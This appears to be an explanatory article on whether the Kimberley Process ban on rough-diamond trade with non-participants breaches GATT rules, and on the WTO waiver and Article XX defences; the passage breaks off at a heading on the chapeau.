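# The WTO waiver for the Kimberley Process ban on rough-diamond trade with non-participants

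## The Kimberley Process and the trade rules it had to fit

The Kimberley Process is a certification scheme for rough diamonds that began on 1 January 2003. Participating governments certify that the rough diamonds they export are not "conflict diamonds", stones that fund rebel wars, and refuse to trade rough diamonds with any country outside the scheme. That refusal is hard to reconcile with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), through which most governments set and enforce rules for trade with one another, because a WTO member may not ordinarily shut out another member's goods. In 2003 WTO members suspended the relevant rules for the scheme through a temporary waiver, which they have since renewed.

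The scheme was a response to civil wars in Angola, Sierra Leone and neighbouring countries, where rebel armies bought weapons with diamonds. United Nations sanctions had neither kept the stones out of the legitimate trade nor ended the fighting, according to the opening recital of *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (Council of the European Union, 2002), which implements the scheme in the European Union (EU). In 2000, African producing countries began talks with other governments, the diamond industry and campaign groups in Kimberley, the South African mining town that gave the process its name.

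### What a certificate covers

The scheme's founding document defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance conflict aimed at undermining legitimate governments, as described in UN resolutions. Rough diamonds are those not worked beyond simple sawing, splitting or first shaping, so the scheme does not cover polished stones or jewellery. Because the definition is limited to rebels and their allies, it also excludes diamonds that fund abuses by a government's own army. Participants have argued for years about whether to include them. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reported that the annual meeting in New Delhi in early December 2026 again ended without agreement on the point.

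Each certificate covers one shipment, which may hold one or more parcels of stones. It is forgery-resistant and shows a unique number, the names of the exporter and importer, the weight in carats, the value in US dollars, and the dates of issue and expiry. If all the stones in a parcel come from one country, it also shows the country of origin. An official of the exporting government validates the certificate, and the stones travel in a tamper-resistant container. When they arrive, the importing government checks that the shipment has a valid certificate and sends confirmation of receipt to the exporting authority.

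The standard wording on a Kimberley Process certificate is that the diamonds "have been handled in accordance with" the scheme. No test of the stones supports this statement, so its reliability depends on the exporting government. A certificate from a government with poor controls provides little assurance. Each participant should run a system of internal controls designed to keep conflict diamonds out of its imports and exports. The annexes to the scheme's document recommend licensing mines and small-scale diggers, registering buyers, and making traders keep records for five years.

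### Two trade rules

Section III of the founding document contains two trade rules. Participants should trade rough diamonds with each other only if each shipment has a certificate. Under Section III(c), they should not import rough diamonds from non-participants or export rough diamonds to them. A participant is a state, customs territory or regional organisation that meets the scheme's minimum requirements. Every other country is a non-participant, whether or not it belongs to the WTO.

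The second rule, the ban on trade with non-participants, is much harsher than the first. A dealer in Botswana, a participant, can apply for a certificate if a parcel lacks one, but a dealer in a non-participant cannot, even if the stones have no link to conflict, because the ban applies to the whole country. The ban also covers sales to non-participants, so a cutting workshop in one cannot buy rough stones from Antwerp. The argument for so broad a ban is that a certificate is only as good as the controls behind it. A country that has agreed to no controls therefore cannot offer a credible certificate, and smugglers could launder stones through it if participants kept trading with it.

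A country can escape the ban by joining. The founding document opens participation on a "global, non-discriminatory basis" to every applicant willing and able to meet the requirements. According to the Kimberley Process' *Admission of new Participants*, an applicant answers a questionnaire and submits a draft of its implementing law. A committee may ask for changes to the draft or a visit to the country before it recommends admission. The full meeting of participants then decides by consensus, so a single participant could in principle delay a qualified applicant's admission.

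The Kimberley Process' *List of Participants* (2026) has 60 entries. One is the EU, which stands for 27 countries, so the scheme covers 86 countries. India's Commerce Ministry gave the same figure at the close of the New Delhi meeting, according to Prokerala's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). The 86 include the big mining countries and the main trading centres. Of the UN's 193 members, 107 are outside the scheme, and many of these belong to the WTO, including Nigeria, Kenya, Pakistan, Argentina, Burkina Faso and the Philippines. Delegations from the last two helped to adopt the scheme in 2002, but neither country is on the 2026 list. The official list mentions Taiwan only in a note, under the name Chinese Taipei, stating that its diamond-trading entity has met the minimum requirements, while the EU lists it as a participant.

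### A political commitment, and the laws that make it bind

The founding document is not a treaty. In *The Waiver Power of the WTO*, a study of how WTO members use waivers, Feichtner (2008) infers this from the document's wording. It refers to governments as "participants" rather than parties and to the scheme's "launch" rather than its entry into force, and its trade provisions state only what each participant "should" do. The preamble ends by recommending the provisions that follow. When the European Community, the EU's predecessor, attached a reservation to the ministers' 2002 declaration, it described its own undertaking as a "political commitment".

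Diamond dealers must follow the controls because participants gave them legal force through national legislation, as the British government's guidance, *Conflict Diamonds and the Kimberley Process*, explains. WTO complaints concern what a member's government does, so a country objecting to the ban would have to challenge a law such as the EU's regulation or an American statute. The government responding to the complaint could not defend its law by arguing that a treaty required it.

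The EU regulation turns the Kimberley Process's "should" into a prohibition through its definition of "participant", although its articles on imports and exports never mention non-participants. Article 3 prohibits the import of rough diamonds unless they arrive with a certificate validated by a participant's authority, in a tamper-resistant container with its seals unbroken. Article 2 restricts "participant" to the names in an annexed list, so officials in Antwerp must treat a parcel certified by an unlisted government as if it had no certificate. The same definition restricts exports, because an EU authority may issue a certificate only after establishing that the diamonds are bound for a participant's territory.

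If a shipment fails these conditions, the authority detains it. The authority may release the shipment once someone has corrected the problem, provided the failure was not deliberate. Each EU country sets its own penalties, but the Council of the European Union requires that they be capable of removing any economic benefit from the offence.

Removing a country from the Kimberley Process list of participants is enough to cut off its rough-diamond trade with them, as happened to the Republic of Congo. The country had joined in 2003 on the basis of its regulations, at a time when nobody checked how new participants enforced them, according to *Kimberley Process gets some teeth*, a statement by Global Witness, which campaigned against conflict diamonds. A review mission visited in May 2004. Deibert (2007) later reported in *Blood Diamonds No Longer Congo-Brazzaville's Best Friend* that the country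 had been exporting stones from the neighbouring Democratic Republic of Congo and falsifying certificates of origin. On 9 July the scheme's Chair circulated a list without the Republic of Congo, and the European Commission removed it from the EU's list on 17 August through *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1459/2004* (2004). From that day EU law barred all rough diamonds from the country, a WTO member since 1997. Participants readmitted it in November 2007.

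The founding document contains no procedure for expulsion. It provides for dialogue, and for review missions if the participant concerned consents. But participant status depends on meeting the minimum requirements, so a government that stops meeting them can lose that status and, under Section III(c), be barred from trading rough diamonds with participants. This is the scheme's heaviest sanction. Participants have also used a lesser sanction, an embargo on a single country's exports. They lifted one such embargo, on the Central African Republic, after eleven years (Kimberley Process, 2024).

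### How the WTO makes decisions and settles disputes

The WTO was founded in 1995 and had 166 members after its most recent admissions in 2024. Its main treaty on goods, including diamonds, is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). GATT lets governments tax imports within agreed limits, but it restricts their ability to ban trade or to treat one member's goods worse than another country's. The ban on rough-diamond trade with non-participants does both.

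Ministers of all WTO members meet roughly every two years. Between those meetings the General Council, in which every member has a seat, decides in their place. Members can alter or clarify their obligations in three ways: by adopting an authoritative interpretation of a provision, amending the treaty, or waiving an obligation for a limited time. When Feichtner wrote in 2008, members had never adopted an interpretation and had put forward one amendment, but they granted several waivers every year.

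WTO rules require three-quarters of the members to approve a waiver. Before 1995, under the older GATT system, governments routinely voted on waivers. In November 1995 the General Council agreed to seek consensus first and to vote only if that failed, and in practice members have decided by consensus ever since. Consensus means that no member present formally objects, so one government can block a decision. Anyone who wants a waiver therefore has to deal with likely opponents in advance.

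The WTO has no prosecutor, so a dispute begins only when one member complains about another. If talks between the two fail, a panel, usually of three people, hears the case and writes a report. The report becomes binding when the membership adopts it. Adoption is almost automatic, because only a consensus against it can block it, and that consensus would have to include the winner. A government that loses must then change its law, or the winner may get permission to retaliate with its own trade restrictions.

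Either side may first appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven, of whom three sit on each case. But the United States blocked the appointment of new members, and since December 2019 the tribunal has had too few to hear appeals. A government that loses before a panel can still lodge an appeal, and WTO members cannot adopt the panel's report while the appeal is pending, so the case stops. In 2020 the EU, China and a number of other WTO members set up an interim arrangement under which they send appeals in disputes with one another to arbitrators. The United States has not joined. A complaint against the EU's diamond regulation by another member of the arrangement could therefore still end in a binding ruling, while the United States could prevent one on its own ban by appealing.

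In 2002 the Appellate Body was still hearing cases, and a WTO member cut off from the diamond trade could have pursued a complaint as far as authorised retaliation. On 5 November that year, ministers and other delegates from 35 governments and the European Community adopted the scheme in Interlaken, Switzerland. They plainly knew that trade law might be a problem, because in the third point of their declaration, reproduced in IDEX Online's *Interlaken Declaration On The Kimberley Process* (2002), they undertook to ensure that the measures implementing the scheme would be "consistent with international trade rules". The scheme's preamble contains a similar line. The ministers did not explain how a government could keep that promise while also complying with Section III(c), and the WTO had not yet granted a waiver when the scheme started eight weeks later.

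## Why the ban conflicts with equal treatment and the rule against trade bans

Country N is a hypothetical WTO member that is at peace and has never joined the Kimberley Process. A licensed mine there sends a parcel of rough diamonds to a buyer in Antwerp. Belgian officials detain it but admit a parcel of the same size and quality that arrives from Botswana with a Kimberley Process certificate. When a cutting workshop in N later orders rough diamonds from Antwerp, the Belgian authority refuses to certify the export because N is not a participant.

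If a WTO member outside the Kimberley Process complained to the WTO, it would rely on three GATT provisions. Article XI:1 forbids the trade ban. Article XIII:1 forbids applying a ban or restriction to only some countries. Article I:1, the most-favoured-nation rule, forbids giving one country's goods an advantage while denying it to another member's goods.

In N's case, the EU breaches all three provisions unless a GATT exception applies. But a government can breach one without breaching the others. If the EU banned rough diamonds from every country, N could complain under Article XI:1 but not about discrimination. If the EU admitted N's diamonds but charged a higher duty on them than on Botswana's, N could complain only under Article I:1, because the other two provisions do not cover ordinary duties.

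### The ban itself

Under Article XI:1 a member may impose "no prohibitions or restrictions other than duties, taxes or other charges" on imports from another member or exports to it. GATT allows duties because exporters can still sell when they apply. *Quantitative Restrictions*, a guide from Japan's trade ministry (METI), explains that exporters can still increase their sales despite a tariff, and that quantitative restrictions are more likely to distort trade. N's mine could pay a duty, cut its price and keep selling, but cutting its price would not help under a ban.

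A panel has to decide whether a government has taken a measure and whether that measure prohibits or restricts trade by some means other than a charge. N would not have to prove lost sales, so it could bring a case even if it had only one small mine. The WTO's *Article XI General Elimination of Quantitative Restrictions*, a chapter of its guide to GATT practice, quotes a 1990 panel on European oilseed subsidies, which noted that governments had treated import quotas as restrictions whether or not they impeded imports. A 1984 panel on Japanese leather quotas explained that restrictions also raise the cost of doing business and create uncertainty that can deter investors.

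The EU could not defend the ban by arguing that the scheme's document only states what participants "should" do. In a 1988 dispute over semiconductors, Japan argued that its pressure on companies not to export below cost fell outside Article XI because it was not legally binding. The panel disagreed, holding that the article covers any restrictive measure "irrespective of the legal status of the measure". For a non-binding measure to be covered, companies must have sufficient incentives to comply, and the restriction must depend essentially on government action. N would not need this ruling against the EU, whose regulation binds dealers outright, but would need it against a participant that enforced the ban by informal pressure.

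N's complaints about its parcel and about the workshop's order therefore both succeed under Article XI:1, which covers exports in the same terms as imports. Feichtner reaches the same conclusion about the EU regulation. Article XI:2(b) exempts restrictions necessary to apply standards for the "classification, grading or marketing of commodities", but a Kimberley Process certificate does not grade a stone, and officials would turn N's parcel away whatever standard it met.

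At least one participant, Hong Kong, classifies its own ban as a quantitative restriction. It has notified the WTO of both the import ban, in the WTO's *Hong Kong, China #5126 (v.7)* (2025), and the export ban, in the WTO's *Hong Kong, China #5105 (v.7)* (2025). Both entries cite the waiver as a justification. Hong Kong is clearly not relying on the view that Article XI is irrelevant, although a notification is not a ruling.

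Price (2003) argued in *The Kimberley Process* that Article XI:1 covers restrictions by a member acting alone, or even a few acting together, but not a multilateral initiative with UN endorsement. The article prohibits restrictions by "any member", and she quoted a dictionary that defines "any" as one, taken indifferently, out of a number.

The argument is weak. If "any member" means whichever member one picks, it includes the EU, Hong Kong and every other participant, each of which keeps N's stones out by its own law. Price's reading also requires a distinction between a few governments acting together and a multilateral initiative, but Article XI contains no such distinction. The governments that adopted the scheme were only a minority of the WTO's members. If their agreement exempted the ban from Article XI, a large group of members could boycott a smaller group that had made no such agreement.

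According to Price, the negotiators did not rely on this reading either. In February 2002 the investigative arm of the US Congress warned that the ban might violate Article XI, and the United States, Canada and Japan had similar worries. At a meeting in Ottawa the next month, the Swiss delegation persuaded participants to go ahead. It appealed to GATT's exceptions and added that all the major diamond producers and traders were already taking part, which made a complaint unlikely. Price presented her reading only as arguable and then defended the ban under the exceptions.

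### A ban on some countries only

Article XIII:1 forbids a member to ban imports of another member's product unless the like product of "all third countries" is "similarly prohibited or restricted". The same condition applies to exports. A panel therefore compares how the member treats the complaining country with how it treats all other countries.

Chile won two such cases over apples, both described in the WTO's *Article XIII Non-Discriminatory Administration of Quantitative Restrictions*. In April 1988 the European Economic Community (EEC), a forerunner of the EU, stopped issuing import licences for Chilean apples alone, eight days before it published import quotas. The panel found that this prohibition breached Article XIII because it did not extend to other countries' apples. Unlike Chile, N is shut out along with more than a hundred other countries. That does not help the EU's defence,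 because the article requires similar treatment of all third countries and the EU still admits Botswana's stones.

The EU might reply that it treats everyone similarly because every parcel needs a certificate. Chile's earlier case, decided in 1980, suggests that a panel would reject this argument. The EEC had suspended imports of Chilean apples, while other southern-hemisphere suppliers had agreed to limit their exports. The panel did not consider these limits similar, partly because the suspension was "unilateral and mandatory" and the other suppliers' restraint was voluntary and negotiated. Botswana likewise agreed to the certificate requirement and its dealers can meet it, whereas N did not agree to it and no dealer there can obtain a certificate.

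The export ban also breaches Article XIII:1, because it treats customers differently depending on their country. A dealer in Antwerp may sell rough stones to a workshop in India, a participant, but not to one in N, a non-participant.

A panel that found a breach of Article XI might not rule on discrimination. The semiconductor panel declined to do so, and the 1989 panel on Chilean apples said it would normally have stopped there too, but it examined discrimination because the question was of practical interest. If members had waived only Article XI:1 for the diamond scheme, however, N could still have brought its discrimination claims, so the waiver had to cover the other two provisions.

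### An advantage for participants

Article I:1 requires a member that grants "any advantage, favour, privilege or immunity" to one country's product to give it "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product of every other member. The duty extends to "all rules and formalities in connection with importation and exportation". To win, N would have to show that the EU's certificate rules are among those rules and formalities, that they give Botswana's stones an advantage, that N's stones are like products, and that the EU withholds the advantage from them.

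A 1981 dispute over beef, described in the WTO's *Article I General Most-Favoured-Nation Treatment*, closely resembles N's case on the import side. The EEC suspended an import levy on high-quality beef if it came with a certificate of authenticity. Only an American agency could issue the certificate, and its mandate covered only American meat. Canada complained, and the panel found a breach. The EU's list of Kimberley Process participants includes many countries, but N's authorities, like Canada's, cannot issue a valid certificate, however carefully they supervise their mines.

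Article I:1 also protects products "destined for" other members. The EU certifies rough diamonds for export to India but refuses to certify them for export to N, so it gives diamonds destined for India an advantage that it denies to those destined for N.

GATT's negotiators chose the words "originating in" so that a product's treatment would depend on where it originally came from, not on the country it was shipped through. The non-participant ban depends on where a stone is shipped from, so a stone mined in Botswana would lose its access to Antwerp if it arrived from N. The EU could therefore argue that the ban discriminates between routes, not origins. The distinction makes no difference to N's mine, because its stones must leave N to reach any market, and every participant must refuse them.

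### Whether the stones are "like products"

GATT does not define "like product", so panels have decided case by case which products are alike. In 1981 Brazil challenged a Spanish tariff that admitted mild coffees free of duty and charged 7 per cent on others. Spain pointed to differences in taste and aroma that came from geography, cultivation and processing. The panel found these insufficient because drinkers everywhere regarded coffee as a single product and no other country drew such distinctions in its tariff. In 1989 Canada claimed that Japan taxed spruce, pine and fir lumber more heavily than comparable lumber, and lost. The panel held that a claim of likeness should start from the importing country's own tariff classification, and Japan's did not include Canada's category of "dimension lumber".

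N would have a strong case on either approach. Parcels from N and Botswana look the same, go to the same cutters and fall under the same tariff headings. They differ only in the certificate, which describes how people handled the stones.

N's stones are clean, so the comparison is between two clean parcels, only one of which has a certificate. As Feichtner notes, an uncertified diamond need not have any link to conflict. A defender could answer that buyers care about the difference between clean diamonds and conflict diamonds. That may be true, and a panel might even accept that conflict diamonds are a different product, but this would not distinguish N's stones from clean diamonds with a certificate.

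American officials were uneasy on this point because of a wider dispute over production methods. According to Price, many lawyers held that WTO rules do not let members distinguish between goods by how they are made if the method leaves no trace in the product. Developing countries feared that rich importers would use such distinctions to impose their own labour and environmental standards. Price replied that diamond-producing developing countries had themselves started the Kimberley Process. That may make the ban easier to justify, but it does not make N's stones a different product. The ban is even further removed from the product than a rule on production methods, because it targets what certain sellers do with the money.

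### Whether access may depend on the exporting country's policies

The EU would argue that it excludes N's diamonds because N lacks the scheme's controls. The classic authority against this defence is GATT's *Report on Belgian Family Allowances* (1952). Belgium charged a 7.5 per cent levy on foreign goods bought by public bodies, to offset the contributions Belgian employers paid towards family allowances. It exempted goods from countries whose employers bore a similar burden, which its law set at no less than 80 per cent of the Belgian contribution. Denmark and Norway complained that their products were not exempt, while those of Luxembourg, the Netherlands, France, Italy, Sweden and the United Kingdom were.

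The panel held that Belgium had to extend the exemption unconditionally to every GATT country, and that whether a country's system of family allowances met the Belgian requirements was "irrelevant". N can make the same argument about its diamond controls. Its case is stronger than Norway's, because Belgium at least examined the content of foreign systems, whereas the ban would apply to N even if it supervised its mines better than half the participants do.

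The panel report on Belgium's law is weaker than its reputation suggests. The panel thought it would be hard for governments to reach "a very definite ruling" on the legal issues. Belgium's law was also older than GATT, which then applied only provisionally and left some room for existing legislation. And Belgium had already exempted one country that did not fully meet the law's requirements.

Later practice mostly points the same way, though. Some of it concerned benefits reserved for the signatories of a side agreement, which is closer to the Kimberley Process than family allowances are. In 1968 GATT's Director-General considered whether governments that had signed a new code on anti-dumping duties could apply its improved rules only to one another. He concluded that this would introduce "a conditional element" into an obligation that was clearly unconditional. The EEC disagreed. In 1979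 governments concluded another set of codes and recorded that these did not affect non-signatories' existing rights, including those under Article I. India relied on that principle a year later, when the United States applied an injury test to subsidised imports from some countries but not to India's. The two governments settled, so no panel ruled on India's claim.

### Whether openness cures the discrimination

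Because the Kimberley Process is open to new applicants, a defender of the ban could argue that N has excluded itself. The best support is a 1978 panel report, also in the WTO's chapter on Article I. The EEC required importers of tomato concentrate to lodge an extra deposit as security for a minimum price, but exempted products of countries that guaranteed the price themselves. The United States called this conditional treatment. The EEC replied that the option was open to all countries, and the panel found no discrimination because every supplier's imports needed some kind of guarantee.

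But an importer of tomato concentrate could lodge the deposit even if the exporting government had promised nothing. N's mine cannot gain access by posting a bond, hiring an auditor or using some other certificate to prove that its stones are clean. It gains access only if its government joins, which the existing participants must approve.

Openness does not defeat the claim under Article XI:1, because the ban still blocks trade with N even if N could escape it later. The United States used to bar shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles, and that ban counted as a quantitative restriction even though countries could apply for certification. Under Article I:1, a rule that is formally open can still discriminate in effect. The EU's 2009 ban on seal products exempted products from indigenous communities' hunts without naming any country. In 2014 the Appellate Body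 nevertheless upheld a finding that the exception breached Article I:1, because it treated Canadian and Norwegian products less favourably than Greenland's. Openness matters more when a government tries to justify discrimination under GATT's general exceptions.

### The certificate rule between participants

Participants also refuse parcels from one another that arrive without a certificate. This too is an import prohibition under the plain words of Article XI:1, but Feichtner reports that the predominant view among governments was that it complied with WTO law. When Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone requested the waiver in November 2002, they asked for it to cover only the ban on trade with non-participants.

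The certificate rule troubled governments less because it applies equally to every participant's stones, so it raises no issue of discrimination among participants, and their dealers can comply with it. The only governments that could complain about the rule had all agreed to it, which makes a complaint unlikely but does not make the rule lawful.

Feichtner considered a more technical defence, that the rule falls under Article III:4 instead of Article XI. Article III:4 covers a country's internal regulations and requires only that imported goods be treated no worse than domestic ones. A 1984 panel on Canada's foreign-investment law distinguished measures affecting "importation", which fall under Article XI, from those affecting "imported products", which fall under Article III (quoted in NUS Centre for International Law, 2016). Under a note to Article III, a rule that applies to both imported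 and like domestic goods remains an internal one even if officials enforce it on imports at the border (reprinted in NUS Centre for International Law, 2017).

The certificate rule somewhat resembles this. Participants share the aim of keeping certain people out of the diamond trade, and since no international authority polices that trade, each government polices it at its own border. But Feichtner rejected the comparison because participants do not restrict the sale of uncertified stones inside their own markets. Without a matching domestic rule, the certificate requirement is only a condition of crossing the border, and Article XI applies. Governments that thought the requirement lawful therefore needed one of GATT's exceptions, whether or not they said so.

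The comparison would not have made the ban on N lawful, because Article I:1 expressly extends most-favoured-nation treatment to the matters covered by Article III:4. The EU would still have had to treat N's stones at least as well as it treated Botswana's.

### The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) has its own duty of equal treatment. It covers "technical regulations", which are mandatory rules on a product's characteristics or related production methods. They can include rules on packaging, marking and labelling. If the non-participant ban were a technical regulation, N would have a further claim.

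The ban on rough diamonds from non-participants is probably not a technical regulation. The nearest precedent is the dispute over the EU's rules on seal products. The panel classified those rules as a technical regulation, according to the Appellate Body's report (WTO 2014). The Appellate Body reversed that finding because the rules sorted products mainly by who had hunted the seal and why, rather than by the product's characteristics. The diamond ban depends on which government vouches for the parcel, which has even less to do with the stones themselves.

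The Appellate Body did not decide whether the seal rules concerned production methods, and a complainant might argue that the Kimberley Process does, because its annexes recommend licensing mines. But those are only recommendations, and the EU's border rule does not depend on whether a particular mine has followed them. The requirement for a tamper-resistant container looks more like a packaging rule. If a panel treated it as a technical regulation, the waiver would be no defence to a TBT claim, because the waiver suspends only the three GATT provisions.

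## Whether the general exceptions already allowed the ban

N could prove all three breaches and still lose, because Article XX, GATT's list of general exceptions, lets a member keep an otherwise unlawful measure if it serves one of the listed aims. Paragraph (a) covers public morals and paragraph (b) covers human life. If either applied to the ban, the EU could keep N's diamonds out without a waiver.

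As the government relying on the exception, the EU would have to prove that the ban serves a listed aim and is "necessary" to it. It would then have to satisfy the article's opening paragraph, which trade lawyers call the chapeau. The chapeau forbids governments from applying a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or without justification between countries in which "the same conditions prevail", or that serves as hidden protection against foreign goods. A ban with a good aim can therefore still fail because of how officials apply it.

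Most early writers on the ban thought GATT's exceptions would allow it. Price defended it under paragraph (b), which the Swiss delegation had also relied on in Ottawa, alongside the security exceptions. According to Feichtner, the trade lawyers Joost Pauwelyn and Krista Nadakavukaren Schefer also considered the ban justified, while K. R. Gray was more sceptical. *Diamonds on the Souls of Her Shoes* (2007) based the defence on public morals. Feichtner agreed that public morals offered the EU its best chance, but doubted that the defence would work against a country like N.

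### What counts as public morals

In *US–Gambling*, a dispute over American restrictions on online betting, the panel defined public morals as "standards of right and wrong conduct maintained on behalf of a community or nation". The definition does not specify those standards, and later panels have mostly let governments decide. One panel accepted Brazil's concern to bridge the digital divide as a matter of public morals. *The Scope of Public Morals in GATT Article XX(a)* (2017), a commentary on that ruling, asked whether almost any policy could then qualify.

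The Appellate Body was also generous to the regulating government in *EC–Seal Products*, the 2014 case on the EU's ban on seal products. The EU argued that its public found the killing of seals inhumane. Canada replied that the EU had to identify a risk to public morals, but the Appellate Body disagreed, in a passage quoted in *The Public Morals Exception After Seals* (2014). Canada also pointed to animal suffering in European slaughterhouses and in hunts on land. The Appellate Body answered that a government may set different levels of protection for similar moral concerns, as *There's No "Consistency" Requirement for Animal Welfare and Public Morals* (2014) records.

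The EU should have little difficulty defending the ban on this approach. It could argue, as Feichtner suggests, that its citizens think it wrong to contribute to cruel wars by buying diamonds. This concern is much closer to the ordinary meaning of morality than internet access is. The Kimberley Process covers only cross-border trade in rough stones, not polished stones or domestic sales. In 2008 Feichtner thought these gaps might count against the ban, but they matter less since the seal ruling, under which a government need not treat every similar wrong alike.

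### Whose morals the ban protects

The wars took place in Africa, but the morals in question are those of the country restricting trade. Feichtner shows that describing the aim correctly matters a great deal. If the EU said it wanted to stop atrocities in Africa, it would have to defend a long causal chain, because the harm comes from what certain sellers do with the money, not from the stones themselves.

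If the EU instead said that it wanted to keep diamonds that had funded weapons off its own market, the ban would be directly linked to that aim, because it would stop the sales in Antwerp that the EU considered wrong. The seal case supports this argument, since the hunts took place largely outside the EU and the moral objection was to selling seal products inside it.

Feichtner concedes that the Kimberley Process's main objectives were peace and the relief of humanitarian crises, rather than the protection of public morals in Europe. N could therefore argue that public morals are a justification lawyers came up with later. In January 2026, the panel in *US–IRA (China)* gave that kind of objection more weight.

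### The American tax credits

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave tax credits to renewable-energy projects in the United States and a bonus to those using American materials. To earn the bonus, a project had to use only American structural steel and iron. A minimum share of its manufactured components also had to be American, rising from 40 to 55 per cent (Galbraith and Wu 2026, *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*). China complained to the WTO in March 2024. The United States did not contest that the bonus broke WTO rules against favouring domestic goods, and relied entirely on the exception for public morals.

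The United States argued that China had come to dominate renewable energy through unfair competition, theft, forced labour and coercion, which Americans consider wrong. It said the bonus would protect American morals by reducing reliance on China. The US Trade Representative's *Closing Statement of the United States* (2025) traced these morals to the Constitution and to laws ranging from the Sherman Act of 1890, on monopolies, to the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021.

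According to Zhou's *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, the panel agreed that norms against theft and forced labour were public morals, which China did not dispute, and that a moral norm can have economic aspects. But it rejected the claims about unfair competition and coercion. The Chinese practices at issue covered a much wider range of conduct than American competition law prohibited, and the United States had not explained what its norm against coercion covered. China also produced evidence that the United States itself used subsidies and executive orders to seek dominance in energy, semiconductors and artificial intelligence.

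Even for theft and forced labour, the defence failed because the panel found that the United States had not designed the bonus to protect morals. How closely a panel should examine this had been in dispute. In 2016 the Appellate Body faulted a panel for rejecting Colombia's defence of its textile tariffs at this stage, because the tariffs were at least "not incapable" of combating money laundering. The 2026 panel applied a stricter test, examining the law's text, history and structure to determine the government's actual aim.

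The act did not mention morals, and senior officials had promoted it as industrial policy. A project built with Chinese steel lost the bonus but still received the basic credit, so the government was subsidising purchases it called immoral. Even at the strictest threshold, 45 per cent of the components could come from China. The steel rule also excluded steel from American allies that shared the objection to forced labour and theft. The panel found that the act was not designed to protect morals, so it did not consider necessity or the chapeau.

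The panel recommended that the United States withdraw the bonus by 1 October 2026. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) reports that the United States instead appealed on 23 February. The appeal leaves the panel's report unadopted, so the United States has no obligation to comply. Later panels may still follow the report's reasoning, as they often do with unadopted reports.

This was the second such defeat, after another panel in 2020 rejected a public-morals defence of American tariffs on Chinese goods. That panel still took a broad view of public morals, and Delev (2022), in *A Moral Stretch*, criticised it for stretching the exception to economic interests such as the prohibition of anti-competitive behaviour. Governments have thus had much more trouble connecting their trade measures to a moral concern than naming one.

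The diamond ban would survive this kind of scrutiny better than the tax bonus. The EU refuses uncertified stones outright, as a government would if it thought buying them was wrong. The scheme's founding document and the EU regulation both explicitly address rebel wars. N could point to commercial motives, since Price wrote that African producers supported the scheme largely because they feared for the legitimate diamond trade. But buyers would have abandoned diamonds only if they thought buying them was wrong, so the commercial motive depends on the moral one.

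N would have a stronger argument if it compared itself with the American allies. Brazil told the panel that the bonus discriminated against many countries that nobody had found to engage in the alleged conduct, and N could say the same about the ban. But the EU can answer that it excludes N because no participant has checked N's controls. The United States had no such answer because it had no moral reason to exclude Canadian steel.

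### Whether the ban is necessary

To decide whether a measure is necessary, a panel weighs how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade. The panel then considers whether any less restrictive alternative the complainant proposes is reasonably available and would achieve the aim equally well.

Feichtner's main objection suggests an alternative to the ban. Participants could admit a peaceful country's diamonds if that country proved by other means, such as its own certification scheme, that they were not conflict diamonds. N might license its mines, record each parcel and pay independent inspectors to audit the results. The EU would still keep out conflict diamonds, but N's mines could sell to Antwerp.

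The EU could cite the seal case in reply. Canada and Norway had proposed that the EU admit products from hunts certified as meeting welfare standards. The panel rejected the idea because such standards would be hard to monitor and meet in the conditions of a seal hunt, according to *Animal Welfare, Public Morals and Trade*, a note from the American Society of International Law. Diamonds are also hard to monitor. Smugglers can carry them across a border in a pocket, and once N's traders have mixed them with local stones, an official in Antwerp cannot easily tell them apart. Even if N is at peace, it can be a convenient place to launder a neighbour's stones.

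The EU cannot argue that certification never works for diamonds, because the Kimberley Process itself depends on it. The alternative therefore fails if N offers only its own assurances, but looks strong if N accepts the same inspections as Botswana. The EU could still object to the cost of vetting each outsider separately, work that participants now share. That objection would be weak if N paid for the audits and only a few countries applied.

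Price thought it highly unlikely that a WTO tribunal would second-guess the judgement of the UN, which had endorsed the scheme, and of the Security Council's five permanent members, which had all taken part in it, that the ban was necessary. A panel would probably give the endorsement some weight. But the General Assembly had called for effective and pragmatic measures against conflict diamonds, and a government can agree that a certification scheme is needed without agreeing that it must exclude rough diamonds from all non-participants.

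Feichtner also argued that the main reason for the complete ban was to get more countries to join. Article XX does not list wide membership of an international scheme as an aim. The EU could answer that wide membership is only a means of keeping conflict diamonds out of Europe, because each country that joins closes a route for smugglers. This is a reasonable answer for imports, but it does not explain why a country with equally good controls must join.

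The case that the ban is necessary is much weaker for exports. When the Belgian authority refuses to certify a parcel of conflict-free stones for the cutting workshop in N, it keeps no conflict diamonds off the European market. The EU might say that a legal supply would help the workshop hide its cutting of smuggled stones, which could then return to Europe as polished gems outside the scheme. That is possible, but the EU would need evidence of it. Otherwise the export ban looks like pressure on N's government, and a panel could find that ban unnecessary even if it upheld the import ban.

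### Human life abroad

Paragraph (b) permits measures necessary to protect "human, animal or plant life or health". This describes the purpose of the Kimberley Process more accurately than the public morals exception does, because the scheme's main beneficiaries were people threatened by wars financed by diamonds, not shoppers in Europe. Price put the death toll of those wars at more than two million.

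It is unclear whether a government may use paragraph (b) to protect the health of people in other WTO members. Feichtner thought this "highly doubtful". The text doesn't limit the exception to people in the government's own country, but without that limit a rich importer could dictate factory safety or health policy to every country it buys from. This is less of a concern for the Kimberley Process, because African producers began the scheme themselves.

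In *US–Shrimp*, the dispute over the American shrimp ban meant to protect sea turtles, the Appellate Body did not decide whether Article XX(g), the exception for natural resources, applies beyond a country's borders. The turtles migrated through American waters, and this gave the United States a sufficient connection to them. The EU has no comparable connection to villagers in Sierra Leone, except that its traders may buy the diamonds that finance attacks on them.

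Proving necessity would also be harder than under paragraph (a). The EU would have to show that excluding N's diamonds helps to save lives, even though selling N's own stones endangers no one. It would therefore need evidence of the risk that smugglers might use N. The EU would be wise to plead public morals first, because a panel could accept the moral aim without deciding whether paragraph (b) applies abroad. Under either paragraph, the EU would still have to satisfy the chapeau.

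### The chapeau and the lesson of *US–Shrimp*

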